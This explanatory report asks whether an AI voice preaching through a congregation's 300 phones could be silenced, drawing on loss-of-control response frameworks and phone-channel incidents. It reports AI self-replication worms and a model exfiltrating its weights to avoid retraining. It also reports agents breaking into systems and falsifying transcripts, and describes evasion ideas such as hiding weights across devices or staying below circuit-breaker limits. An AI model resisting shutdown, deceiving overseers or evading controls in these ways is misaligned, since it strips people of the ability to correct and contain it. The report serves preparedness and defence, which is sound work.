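Neither team tested phones, and the models in both studies need far more memory than a phone has. Anthropic's worm study came closer by using emulated Android devices, but a very large model on a separate server directed the copying. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in that study could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but didn't do so effectively. In the Toronto worm, by contrast, the harness passed the questions on automatically. A stronger model can apparently operate through a weak device, as long as the device doesn't have to determine when it needs help.

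Anthropic's researchers expect this to change soon. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reports their estimate that small models may be only "months away" from copying themselves across connected devices, and could manage the whole process by the end of 2026. The forecast dates from October 2026, and in the same study small models still lacked much of the ability needed. For now, the evidence that copying defeats an operator's shutdown concerns servers with GPUs. Phones would be devices those servers speak through.

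### Ability and tendency

In both the Palisade and the Toronto experiments, people started the spread and told the agents to carry it out. The results therefore measure whether an AI can copy itself when told to, not whether it would do so on its own.

According to Air and colleagues, the success rate measured by the UK's AI Security Institute on self-replication tasks rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Anthropic's models fit this pattern in the July incidents, since they broke into outside systems without copying themselves there.

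Other experiments have produced attempts at self-copying, usually by giving the model a reason. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the set-up, against 0.5 per cent in the comparison group. This shows that a model can behave this way under particular pressure, but gives little idea of how often that pressure would arise in ordinary use.

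Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested models under a more everyday kind of pressure. They put 21 model variants, most of them from 2024 and 2025, in charge of an online service on a cluster of computers, with instructions to keep it available while an automated process repeatedly shut down instances of it. Eighteen launched extra instances in at least some trials. Extra instances in the same group helped only temporarily, because the process kept shrinking that group. A model had to set up a separate group, and only seven variants ever did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70 per cent of trials. Several others kept adding instances to the group that was being cut.

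This is weak evidence for a drive to survive. Each model had instructions to take "appropriate measures to ensure uninterrupted service availability", and a human administrator might well have started a second group too. The models also had permission to use the cluster, so they didn't need to break into anything. The experiment does show that an agent may copy itself to achieve an ordinary goal. An agent with orders to keep a sermon going, whatever happens, would have the same reason to set up a spare copy.

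An AI's tendency to copy itself matters less when someone deliberately releases it as a worm, because that person makes up for any tendency it lacks. The equipment is also inexpensive. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs one to two dollars an hour. An AI acting on its own initiative faces more obstacles. If its weights are secret, it has to steal them or make do with a smaller public model, and the most capable models may need specialised hardware that few servers have. The view that cutting access fails is therefore better supported when a person launched the AI preacher than when it escaped by itself. A launched preacher is also harder to get rid of, because the person who released it may still have the file after every infected machine has been cleaned.

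## The view that graded measures prepared in advance could hold it

Those who favour graded measures would prepare a series of cuts to network and device access in advance, begin with the least harmful one that might work, and go further only if it fails. There are many options between switching off one company's model, which may not stop an AI, and switching off a whole country's networks, which would hurt far more people than an AI's sermon would. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today", and he advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out.

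If several measures are prepared in advance, no single one has to be reliable. Suppose an AI has to get past four defences, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping it. At least one will stop it about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5^4). One success is enough here, whereas an AI that 20 owners must clear from their machines keeps running if any one of them fails. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the defences are independent. An agent that steals an administrator's password may get past several at once, and people won't use any of them if they don't notice the agent.

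Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue for layered defences even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In their example, an AI called AIvan tries to intercept a message between Alice and Bob. Each time AIvan gains an ability, Alice and Bob add a defence, first moving their keys offline, then shielding their equipment from radio signals, and finally encrypting the message with a truly random key. Every layer delays AIvan and makes it more likely that someone notices. Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. Protecting one message is also much simpler than clearing an AI from 300 phones.

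### Gruetzemacher's framework

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026), Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, works out in detail a graded response for use after an AI has escaped control. Most earlier work deals with preventing the escape. He is concerned with cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless and only earlier precautions can help. Gruetzemacher would, for example, require robots to get regular cryptographic authorisation from equipment that humans control, and give power plants a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass over a network. If regaining control is possible but very costly, people can first contain the AI by cutting off infrastructure it depends on, then remove the threat before lifting the restrictions. He calls this second step threat neutralisation.

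The graded measures are meant for catastrophes far worse than an AI preaching through 300 phones. The mildest ones still suit this case, because they stay within a single facility and need no coordination between authorities.

Gruetzemacher divides the recoverable cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an adversarial case, an AI intentionally works against human control. In an accidental case, the trouble comes from how systems connect or from people's dependence on them. For instance, agents might react to each other faster than anyone can intervene, or compete for energy until supplies run short.

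An AI voice could reach the congregation through an accidental or an adversarial case. In an accidental case, the congregation's phones might have AI assistants that read messages aloud and forward them. If one assistant received a sermon with a request to share it with everyone nearby, the assistants could pass it on to each other until all 300 phones were reading it aloud, although no AI was trying to take them over. In an adversarial case, an agent might seize a prayer app's notification account and move to another account when the company closed the first.

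Gruetzemacher proposes containing an AI by targeting five kinds of infrastructure: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. He lists them roughly in order of how much damage shutting each one down would do to everyone else. He thinks an AI would need all five to operate worldwide but could survive in one place with fewer. An AI that preaches through phones doesn't need robots or factories. If it runs on the phones themselves, it hardly needs a data centre or the power grid either, since each phone has its own processor and a battery that lasts some hours.

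He also sorts responses into three classes by the severity of the incident. Several of the responses involve segmentation, which means dividing a network so that a compromised machine can reach only a few others.

| Class | Scale | Accidental case | Adversarial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a human must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, a defensive AI |
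| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency controls on computing | Network segmentation or shutdown, denial of computing power, international coordination |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries, disconnection across borders | Shutdown of power and production |

Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An incident that has spread beyond one data centre probably involves many agents or copies, so closing two or three more is unlikely to be enough.

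In adversarial cases, the right measures also depend on how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A capable AI that has only just escaped still relies on machines that people can identify, so a fast response matters most during this short period. A swarm of weaker copies on cloud servers and consumer devices is hard to eradicate, and the Toronto worm comes closest to this case. A remote preacher that does little more than resist shutdown would be what Gruetzemacher calls a "nuisance rogue", the mildest of his adversarial cases.

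### Circuit breakers and escalation

A circuit breaker acts automatically when a measurement crosses a preset limit. For most of the trading day on US stock exchanges, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous close halts trading for 15 minutes, without anyone having to decide whether the fall is a crisis. The halt interrupts a loop in which falling prices make people sell, which pushes prices lower. Trading then resumes even if nobody knows what started the fall.

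Nuclear reactors have a similar mechanism, known as a scram. When an instrument reading passes a safety limit, control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. In many reactors electromagnets hold the rods up, so a power failure also makes them drop. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit breakers to fail safe in the same way, so that tampering with the breaker disconnects the system. The reactor is a weaker model for his other requirement, a quick reset, because its fuel keeps giving off heat after the shutdown and operators normally look for the cause before they restart.

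Circuit breakers suit accidental cases because cutting the connection between the systems ends the dangerous behaviour. In the hall, a limit on how many messages an assistant may forward each minute would stop the loop of sermons. The company could restart the assistants soon afterwards, at first in a "safe mode" for checks. A false alarm would do little harm, so the limit can be low. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and regulators could install such breakers now with little political difficulty, since markets, reactors and power grids already have them. But he also counts years of growing dependence on AI as an accidental case, and a circuit breaker seems of little use there because nothing changes suddenly enough to trip it.

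Automatic resets are dangerous when the AI is an adversary, because it could learn where the limit lies and stay just below it, or go quiet until the connection comes back. For these cases, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate steps. Each harsher step needs approval from someone with more authority and stays in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. He borrows the idea of a ladder from the nuclear strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling. Its main purpose here is to keep each step proportionate and properly authorised, whereas in nuclear strategy it also signals resolve to the opponent.

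To show why verification matters, Gruetzemacher describes an AI that divides its weights among many consumer devices, much like the congregation's, and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their restrictions, the program restarts the AI across those devices. A model the size of GLM-5.2 would take up only a few gigabytes on each of 300 phones, so hiding it there is conceivable. Gruetzemacher concedes that running it this way might need too much computation and be far too slow.

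Gruetzemacher is not quite consistent about how long to wait. He says complete neutralisation is necessary before anyone lifts the containment measures, but later writes that containment alone is enough for recovery to begin. Both can be true if people restore systems piece by piece. For example, he imagines power coming back while networks stay disconnected. In the hall, people could likewise use their phones again while a compromised app account stays closed for weeks.

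### A ladder for the 300 phones

Gruetzemacher's three classes are too coarse for a single congregation, but the same approach gives a ladder with five rungs.

| Rung | What triggers the step | Who acts | What would justify going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room | Phones start preaching and nobody present started it | The congregation and whoever runs the hall | The voice continues, or phones elsewhere start preaching |
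| The app or account | Several phones trace the voice to one app, or its company sees messages nobody approved | The app company or the model's supplier | The voice returns through another account |
| The carrier's local cells | The phones are attacking other devices or taking orders from a hostile server | The mobile operator | The same traffic appears in other places |
| The data centre | Logs or keys trace the model to particular machines | The data centre's operator | Copies are running for other owners and doing serious harm |
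| The country | Copies in many networks threaten more harm than a national cut would do | The government, with network and power companies | Copies abroad keep the threat alive, so other governments have to act |

Of the graded measures, turning off phones in the room is the most like a circuit breaker, because the trigger is obvious, a false alarm interrupts phone use for only a few minutes, and nobody needs to know where the AI is running.

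The app company can watch for measurable warning signs. IT Brew reports that Jim Sherlock of ProCircular would send agents' requests through a gateway that checks for sudden jumps in requests, unusually large data transfers and repeated refusals of permission. A prayer app that normally sends five notifications a day could hold back the sixth until an employee approves it. An attacker could still send a few messages before reaching the limit.

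Shutting down the local cells is a more serious decision, because people who never heard the sermon would also lose service, and some might need to call an ambulance. Evidence that the phones were attacking other devices might justify it, but the voice continuing to speak would not.

The rungs are ordered from near to far, but a farther measure doesn't always do more harm. If the model runs in a known data centre, stopping its inference disturbs nobody near the hall, whereas closing the mobile cells does. On Gruetzemacher's scale, a measure inside one data centre belongs to Class 0, and restrictions on a mobile network come closer to Class 1. So for anyone who knows which company runs the model, calling that company is better than closing the cells. If the copies are on the phones, the only reason to take measures beyond the room is to stop the AI from spreading or doing other harm.

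Gruetzemacher proposes that people escalate to a class of measures once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures themselves would do. This rule would prevent people from cutting off a town's power to stop a sermon, but it is too slow against a threat that grows. Suppose shutting down the mobile cells would cost £80,000, and a worm has done £10,000 of damage, a total that doubles every hour. The rule permits the shutdown after three hours, when the worm has done £80,000 of damage and will do another £80,000 within the next hour. It would be better to compare the cost of the shutdown with the further damage it would probably prevent.

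Governments also need a scale for judging how serious an incident is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has graded warning levels. At the highest, Level 5, corrective measures no longer work, harm is widespread and few options for containment remain. Such a scale is useful for graded measures only if the lower levels already trigger action.

Governments vary in how much they have prepared for the most drastic measures. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The Future Society's *ai security policy* notes that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what to do when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The Future Society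 campaigns for such planning, so it has an interest in stressing the gap.

### The RAND and Apollo Research plans

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published by RAND in July 2025, Somani, Friedman and colleagues set out a plan that runs from detection through escalation to containment. They found no clear threshold in AI companies' safety frameworks for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making companies report incidents. They want containment measures to be rapid and flexible, but warn that these may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

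Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, put more weight on prevention four months later. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose limits on where people deploy an AI, on its affordances (the tools and connections available to it) and on its permissions (what it may do with them). An assistant in a prayer app might have access to the notification service but permission only to draft messages, so no message would reach the 300 phones until a person pressed "send". These limits would do little against an intruder who had stolen that person's login. Stix and colleagues also concede that a more advanced AI might persuade people to grant it more permissions or find a way around the limits.

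They also grade incidents by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. They drew 40 scenarios of lost control from 130 works, and 12 of the scenarios were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. A "deviation" does less than about $1.4 billion of damage and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

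Stix and colleagues use economic damage to measure both severity and persistence. The preacher could do almost no economic damage, which would make it a deviation, even though its copies on servers could be very hard to remove. It therefore doesn't fit well anywhere on their scale. They list cases where severity and persistence diverge as a subject for further research.

Stix and colleagues call for emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect, but don't develop one. An earlier Apollo report, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), proposes that companies, governments and outside experts draw up "disaster resilience plans" together and agree in advance on powers and choke points. A government agency would ideally hold each plan. Any incident that invalidates or weakens the company's safety case would trigger the plan. A safety case is a company's evidence-based argument that a system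 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting.

This trigger can apply before any damage occurs. If OpenAI's safety case for the July tests had rested on the agents having no internet access, the plan would have applied as soon as they reached the internet, three days before they obtained data from Hugging Face. Someone would still have had to notice that they were online in order to act on the plan.

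### How the plans might fare in a real incident

Gruetzemacher considers detection and verification crucial but sets them aside, writing that a response should still work even when both work poorly. This is plausible for a circuit breaker based on a simple measurement, but hard to accept for escalation, because people are supposed to hold each step until they have verified that the threat is gone, and he requires extremely high confidence for Class 2.

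Officials could more easily judge when to use the milder measures in the hall, because an AI that is preaching is easy to notice. Copies waiting silently on servers would be harder to detect, so officials would know least when deciding on the measures that do the most harm. Better tools may help. Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the July intrusion, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

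Even after detecting an incident, people may not know which kind of response it needs. The agents in July coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved, which resembles Gruetzemacher's accidental cases. Some also falsified transcripts, as an adversary might. Gruetzemacher accepts that accidental and adversarial incidents can overlap and that his framework doesn't explain how to tell them apart. When in doubt, it seems safer to trip a circuit breaker immediately but turn off its automatic reset.

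The plan also depends on whether the authorities can reach the machines. Gruetzemacher's Class 1 measures assume that the AI needs infrastructure the authorities can access and control, and he warns that a sophisticated AI may have spread to consumer systems instead. The 300 phones in this case are consumer systems, each with a different owner. Borders make this harder. In the Palisade experiment, copies reached servers in three more countries within three hours. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a rehearsed crisis, international negotiations were too slow and governments had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them. Gruetzemacher lists the lack of any discussion of international coordination among his framework's main limitations.

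Nobody has used the framework in a real incident. The nearest substitutes are exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a simulated robot insurgency. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology simulated a loss of control at an AI company and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current models could do.

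The events of July give the framework some support. One of Gruetzemacher's examples of a Class 0 incident, published about two months earlier, is a rogue agent in a data centre that spreads malware through unknown software flaws until people detect it, terminate it, and stop testing the model or move the tests somewhere more secure. OpenAI responded in much the same way, without needing to shut down any public infrastructure. Its automatic stop failed to end the training run of 20 September, which is evidence against relying on untested circuit breakers. A drill that set off the alert on purpose might have exposed the fault, so there is good reason to adopt the regular exercises that Somani and colleagues recommend.

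## Whether the phones could be silenced

Turning off all 300 phones would end the sermon, no matter where the AI was running. But each person would have to choose to do it, and some won't. It would be easier if one company or one person could close the channel between the AI and the phones. Whether that would silence the phones depends on the channel and on what the phones have already stored.

### Push notifications

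An app's company sends push notifications through Apple's or Google's servers, which deliver them to every phone that has the app, even when the app is closed. If the whole congregation used the same prayer app, one stolen login to the company's sending account might be enough to reach all 300 phones.

The BadeSaba hack is the best precedent. Reuters reported it in a story that CTV News ran as *Hackers hit Iranian apps, websites after US-Israeli strikes*, relying on cybersecurity experts and observers because Reuters could not reach the app's chief executive. Bloomberg's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) describes the app more cautiously as "reportedly hijacked". Screenshots of the messages leave little doubt that users received them, but nobody has claimed responsibility. In *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran*, the security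 expert Schneier (2026) thinks a government was probably behind the messages because they followed the first strikes so quickly.

After the notifications at 9:52 and 10:02, a third went out at 10:14, according to Straight Arrow News. Reuters reports that Iran's internet connectivity fell sharply at 07:06 GMT, or 10:36 in Tehran. Whatever caused the fall, it came 22 minutes after the third notification, too late to stop any of them. If the app's company had noticed the first notification immediately, it would have had ten minutes to prevent the second.

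BadeSaba's messages were text. A notification can carry about four kilobytes, which is enough for several hundred words but at most a few seconds of recorded speech. To play a sermon, the app would have to download the audio or already contain it, and both Apple and Google restrict what an app may do while nobody is using it. An AI with a stolen notification account could therefore display text on 300 phones much more easily than it could play speech from them.

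The company can close the channel by revoking the credentials its servers use to send notifications. Apple or Google could also refuse to deliver the notifications. Neither step removes messages that have already arrived or audio the app has already saved.

### Accounts, streams and loudspeakers

Suppose everyone in the hall belongs to one group chat and the AI takes over the pastor's account. The AI could post a voice message or start a group call, but people would have to press play or answer, so the phones wouldn't all start at once. The pastor could log the AI out from the account's settings. If the AI had already changed the password, she would have to convince the messaging company that the account was hers, and the company would then have to suspend it.

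A livestream is more dangerous if people are already listening to it, for example when the church streams a translation of its service to their phones. The AI then only has to replace the source, and nobody has to press anything. The host or the streaming platform can end the stream, and the phones go quiet after playing the few seconds of audio they have buffered.

The building's sound system is separate from the phones, but people could easily mistake a voice from its ceiling speakers for one coming from the phones around them. Somebody should therefore unplug the amplifier early on, which takes only seconds.

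During an American football game on 23 November 2025, intruders replaced the commentary on the Houston radio station ESPN 97.5 with racist messages. Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025) reports that staff shut down the compromised feed and restored normal programming within the hour. They could do this without outside help because the station controlled its own feed.

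The intruders got in through a vulnerability in the station's backup devices, made by Barix. Staff had switched to these devices because a power outage the day before had damaged the transmission equipment at the station's tower. A church that disconnected its usual system and brought out an old one might also end up using vulnerable equipment.

The US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), issued a notice about a series of such attacks. *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Follow Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2025) names a second case in Richmond, Virginia, and says the attackers apparently compromised the link that carries a programme from the studio to the transmitter. Some stations found out only when listeners told them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts*. Staff at those stations were sending out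 one thing while the audience heard another. In a hall, whoever runs the sound hears what the congregation hears, so they should notice without being told. Hijacked studio links were still among the threats that participants discussed at an FCC event in May 2026, according to *FCC Cybersecurity Workshop for Broadcasters*.

### Emergency alerts

Governments send emergency alerts by cell broadcast, a one-way message from cell towers to every phone in range. The phones don't need a shared app, and the sender doesn't need their numbers. An alert comes with a loud alarm, which in the Brazilian case sounded even on silenced phones. The message is text, but some phones have a setting that reads it aloud.

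The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 is a good test of how quickly people can stop this channel, because the sender realised the mistake almost immediately. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the FCC's timeline. An officer at the state's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the alert at 8:07 a.m. At 8:09 the agency's director told the governor it was false. At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert, which instructed the equipment to stop repeating it. The cancellation did not remove the alert from phones that had already displayed it, or tell anyone they were safe.

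That took another 33 minutes. Staff posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. The governor passed it on four minutes later, and has said he couldn't do so sooner because he didn't know his Twitter password. The agency had no procedure for a false alert, so staff met at 8:27 to discuss how to send a correction to phones. An official created the text at 8:31, and it went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concludes that residents went through "confusion, fear and uncertainty" during that time.

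The mobile carriers could not have caught the error when Hawaii sent a false missile alert. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, written testimony to a US Senate committee, McGinnis (2018) explains that all four national carriers transmitted the alert within seconds and that the system gives them no discretion to question one. The only safeguard was on the sender's side, where a single officer could send an alert to the whole state by clicking "yes". Hawaii has since required two officers to approve every alert. This rule would make it harder for an AI to send a sermon with one stolen login, but would not help if the AI had stolen two officers' logins.

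McGinnis also recommends that agencies send a correction through the system that carried the false alert. She says some people missed the Hawaii alert because their phones were off. If the phones in the hall were turned off, the congregation would miss a correction for the same reason, and someone would have to tell them in person.

An imitation cell tower can send a false alert to phones without going through a government or a carrier. The 2019 study *This is Your President Speaking* found that alerts sent this way could reach almost all of a 50,000-seat stadium with a 90 per cent success rate. At that rate, 270 of the 300 phones in the hall would display one. The researchers did not try this on a crowd. Gizmodo reports that they tested phones inside shielded boxes, and that the stadium figure combines measurements with simulation.

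The carrier can't switch off someone else's transmitter, so somebody would have to find it. Changing the phone's alert settings might not help either, because Americans can't opt out of presidential alerts, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. Airplane mode would work, since the phone then stops receiving signals from any tower, real or fake.

### Control of the phone itself

An AI that controls a phone's operating system doesn't need any of these channels. It can play any audio through the loudspeaker, turn up the volume and perhaps hide the software responsible. Gaining that control is much harder, though, because the 300 phones would be a mixture of iPhones and Android phones of different ages, and a flaw that gives access to one may not exist on another.

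Such attacks can succeed even when a device's owner is careful. Waqas (2026) reports in *Targeted Ads Used to Infect Al Jazeera Devices with Candiru Spyware* that the research group Citizen Lab found spyware that had reached Al Jazeera's devices through targeted advertisements, without anyone clicking on them. This is evidence that an attacker can get into chosen devices silently, but weaker evidence that one could take over every phone in a crowd, because these attackers targeted one organisation.

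Ordinary malicious apps usually have less control. Google's *Android and Security* (2012) describes a sandbox that puts "virtual walls" around each app, so a malicious app can't reach data elsewhere on the phone. An app inside its sandbox can still play a sermon, but the owner can stop the sermon by deleting the app.

Google now also checks apps on the phone through a service called Play Protect. Google (2026) reports that it scans more than 350 billion apps a day, counting the same app again on each phone, and that it blocked 266 million risky installation attempts in 2025. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how many malicious apps got through. In a recent change that seems particularly relevant to an AI that talks, Android no longer lets users turn Play Protect off during a phone call, because scammers had been persuading people to do so.

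The table compares the channels. The times for Houston, Hawaii and Google's 2011 clean-up come from real incidents, and the rest are estimates measured from when the person in charge learns of the problem.

| Channel | Who controls it | How to close it | How fast | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push notifications | The app's company, with Apple or Google | Revoke the sending credentials | Minutes | Messages on screens, audio saved by the app |
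| Messaging account | The account holder and the messaging company | Log the intruder out or suspend the account | Minutes, or days if the holder has lost access | Messages that people have received or saved |
| Livestream | The host and the streaming platform | End the stream | Seconds to minutes | Recordings |
| Building's sound system | Whoever runs the hall | Unplug the amplifier | Seconds (Houston radio feed: under an hour) | Anything playing on phones |
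| Cell broadcast | The alerting agency and the carriers | Cancel the alert, or find the false transmitter | Five minutes in Hawaii; unknown for a false transmitter | Alerts on screens, and people's belief in them |
| Phone's operating system | The attacker, until someone removes the software | Switch off the phone, then clean or wipe it | Seconds to silence; days to clean in 2011 | The software, until someone has cleaned the phone |

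### Live speech and stored speech

Cutting the network ends a live sermon once the phones have played what they have already received, but it does not stop a sermon that is fully stored on them. Forty minutes of speech, the length of the service in Fürth, takes up about 19 megabytes at 64 kilobits per second, a normal rate for clear speech. Sending that file to all 300 phones would take just under four minutes over a shared connection of 200 megabits per second, and the phones could start playing as soon as the first part arrived. Someone would therefore have to unplug the router within those four minutes, before every phone had the whole file, to cut the sermon short.

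The congregation can find out where the speech is coming from by testing one phone. Somebody turns on airplane mode, checks that Wi-Fi and Bluetooth are off too, waits a minute and asks the voice a question. If the phone has gone quiet, the speech was coming from outside. If it keeps talking but doesn't answer, it is probably playing a recording. If it answers, the phone may be running a model itself. The test could mislead if the AI chose to ignore the question, but it takes about two minutes and disconnects only that phone.

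A program installed on the phone could also play a recording every Sunday at ten without receiving a command. Cutting the network would stop the program from downloading a new sermon, but it would keep playing the old one each week for as long as the phone had power.

### What each action does to a phone

| Action | Live voice from outside | Stored recording | Malicious software | Does the phone have to be online? |
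|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane mode | Stops, if Wi-Fi and Bluetooth are off too | Continues | Stays, but gets no new orders | No |
| Switching off | Stops | Stops | Stays, and may restart with the phone | No |
| Deleting the app | Stops if it came through that app | Stops if that app was playing it | Goes, unless it has escaped the sandbox | No |
| Removal by the app store | Same as deleting the app | Same as deleting the app | Same as deleting the app | Yes |
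| System update | May continue | May continue | Loses the flaw it used, but may stay | Yes, to download it |
| Remote lock | May continue | May continue | Stays | Yes |
| Remote wipe | Stops | Stops | Usually goes | Yes |

Airplane mode turns off a phone's mobile connection, but many phones keep Wi-Fi or Bluetooth on if the owner has used them in airplane mode before. A phone with Wi-Fi still on could keep playing a livestream over the hall's network while showing the airplane symbol.

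Switching the phone off is the most reliable of these actions because a phone can't play anything without a running processor. Software that controlled the operating system might fake a shutdown by turning the screen black while the phone stayed on. On most phones, holding certain buttons for several seconds forces a restart that the software can't easily block. The owner may then be able to switch the phone off properly before anything else starts.

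A remote lock protects the owner's data, but it is a poor way to silence a phone because phones can play music while locked. A remote wipe erases the phone, including any photographs the owner hasn't saved elsewhere. The owner normally starts it from an online account, so wiping the phones in the hall would mean logging in to 300 accounts. An employer can wipe phones it manages, but a church seldom manages its members' phones. Remote wiping is also dangerous because an AI that had stolen the accounts could use it against the congregation.

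The four measures that need a connection won't work while the network is cut. If the phones are offline, Google can't remove a malicious app, the manufacturer can't deliver an update, and a command to wipe a phone won't take effect until the phone reconnects. A sensible order would be for people to turn their phones off, for the app's company or the store to prepare the removal, and then for people to turn a few phones on at a time and check that they stay quiet. Cutting off the whole area until the phones were clean would keep the malicious software on them longer.

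### Google's remote removals

Google has used remote removal for more than 16 years. In June 2010, the head of security for Android, Google's phone system, announced that the company had deleted two free apps from users' phones (Cannings, 2010, *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature*). This was apparently the first time the Android team had used the feature (Oberheide, 2010, *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android*).

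The first large test came on the evening of Tuesday, 1 March 2011, when Google learned of malicious apps in its store. Cannings (2011) writes in *An Update on Android Market Security* that staff identified the apps and removed them from the store within minutes. This prevented new downloads but left the apps on phones that already had them. Google was still deleting those copies when his post appeared on Saturday.

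Deleting the apps was not enough either, because the apps had used known flaws to get past Android's defences. Google also had to install a program on the affected phones to undo the damage, and told owners to expect an email about it within 72 hours. The clean-up took most of a week, compared with a few minutes to clear the store.

Engadget's *Google flips Android kill switch, destroys a batch of malicious apps (update)* (2011) first counted 21 apps and 50,000 downloaded copies. Its update, citing the news site TechCrunch, raised this to 58 apps and 260,000 phones. Most of the delay in 2011 probably came from working out what the apps had done and writing the repair. The number of phones can't have caused most of it, because a server can send the same command to thousands of phones in seconds. Staff would therefore need time for the same work even though the hall has only 300 phones.

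The flaws didn't affect phones with Android 2.2.2 or later, so an update would have protected people. Several owners complained in comments under the post that their manufacturer or carrier had never given them the update. In a congregation with phones of all ages, the oldest would probably be the easiest to break into and the hardest to repair.

Oberheide noticed that Google could install apps over the same connection it used to remove them. This ability made the March 2011 repair possible, and it would also give anyone who took control of the connection a better way to reach the phones than any prayer app. The details have changed since 2010, but every remote repair still depends on someone being able to alter a phone from a distance.

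### The last 15 phones

If 95 per cent of the congregation switched off their phones, the AI could still speak through the other 15. Some of these would be in coats left by the door, some would belong to people who can't work out how to turn them off, and a few would belong to people who want to keep listening.

The congregation is very unlikely to silence every phone at the first attempt. If each person independently has a 95 per cent chance of switching their phone off, the chance that all 300 do is about one in five million (0.95^300). For an even chance that all 300 do, each person would need about a 99.8 per cent chance of switching off.

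If all the phones played at the same volume, the sermon would still sound about 40 per cent as loud from the 15 phones as from all 300. Fifteen phones produce sound about 13 decibels below that of 300 (10 × log₁₀(300/15)), and people tend to hear a drop of 10 decibels as a halving of loudness.

A second attempt has much better odds. Once 285 phones are quiet, ushers can follow the sound to the other 15, and if they silence 95 per cent of those, on average fewer than one will be left.

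The people and companies that control the channels could help with the 15 in different ways:

- The app's company can stop sending to them, which ends live speech but not a saved sermon. If the app still obeys the company, the company can also tell it to stop playing.
- The messaging company can suspend the account and end the call. Some services can withdraw a voice message from the phones that received it, but not a copy that someone has saved elsewhere.
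- The streaming platform can silence all 15 within seconds if they are playing its stream.
- The owner of the hall can turn off the Wi-Fi, but phones with a mobile connection may switch to that and carry on.
- The mobile operator can suspend the 15 numbers, if somebody tells it which they are. This would be far less disruptive than closing the local cells, even if the law allowed the operator to do that. Phones on the hall's Wi-Fi would keep their connection.
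- Apple or Google can remove a known malicious app or send a repair, provided the phones are online. In 2011 this took days, so it would be too late for the sermon.

None of these measures would reliably stop malicious software from playing a recording on an offline phone. But because the phone is in the room, an usher can force it to restart or, if that fails, carry it outside and leave it there until the battery runs out. Its owner shouldn't turn it on again until someone has wiped it, because the software may start with the phone and play the recording again.

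## Whether the AI could run on the phones themselves

Phones can run small AI models without a network connection. Whether they could run one that preaches and then talks with the congregation depends on memory, processor speed, heat, battery life and how much the operating system lets an app do in the background.

### What fits in a phone's memory

A phone normally has to hold a model's weights in working memory while the model runs. Their size is:

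bytes of weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish a model's weights at 16 bits per parameter. For phones, they round each weight to about 4 bits, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of the size and makes the answers slightly worse. At 4 bits, a 3-billion-parameter model takes up 1.5 GB and a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB.

The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory. Tom's Guide's *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max are official* (2026) lists 12 GB for both phones. IBTimes Australia's *Google Officially Unveils Pixel 11 Lineup With Agentic Gemini AI* (2026) lists 12 to 16 GB for Google's Pixel 11 phones.

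| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Could a 12 GB phone hold them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | Easily |
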